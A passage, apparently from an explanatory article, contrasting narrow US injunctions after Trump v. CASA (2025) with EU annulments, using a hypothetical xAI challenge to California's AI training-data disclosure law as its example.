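| US final judgment against a whole state law | Formally the plaintiffs; an appeals court's precedent helps others | The text stays on the books, but enforcement becomes very difficult |

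The US entries reflect Trump v. CASA (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not protect more people than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The case concerned a federal order on citizenship, but courts apply the same principle to state laws. If xAI won an injunction against California's training-data law, OpenAI and Anthropic could still have to publish their summaries.

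This changes who has a reason to sue. When seven governments got the lorry rule annulled, every haulier in the EU benefited, including those that had taken no part in the case. If a US developer waits for a rival to sue, the court may exempt only the rival, and the developer would still have to comply.
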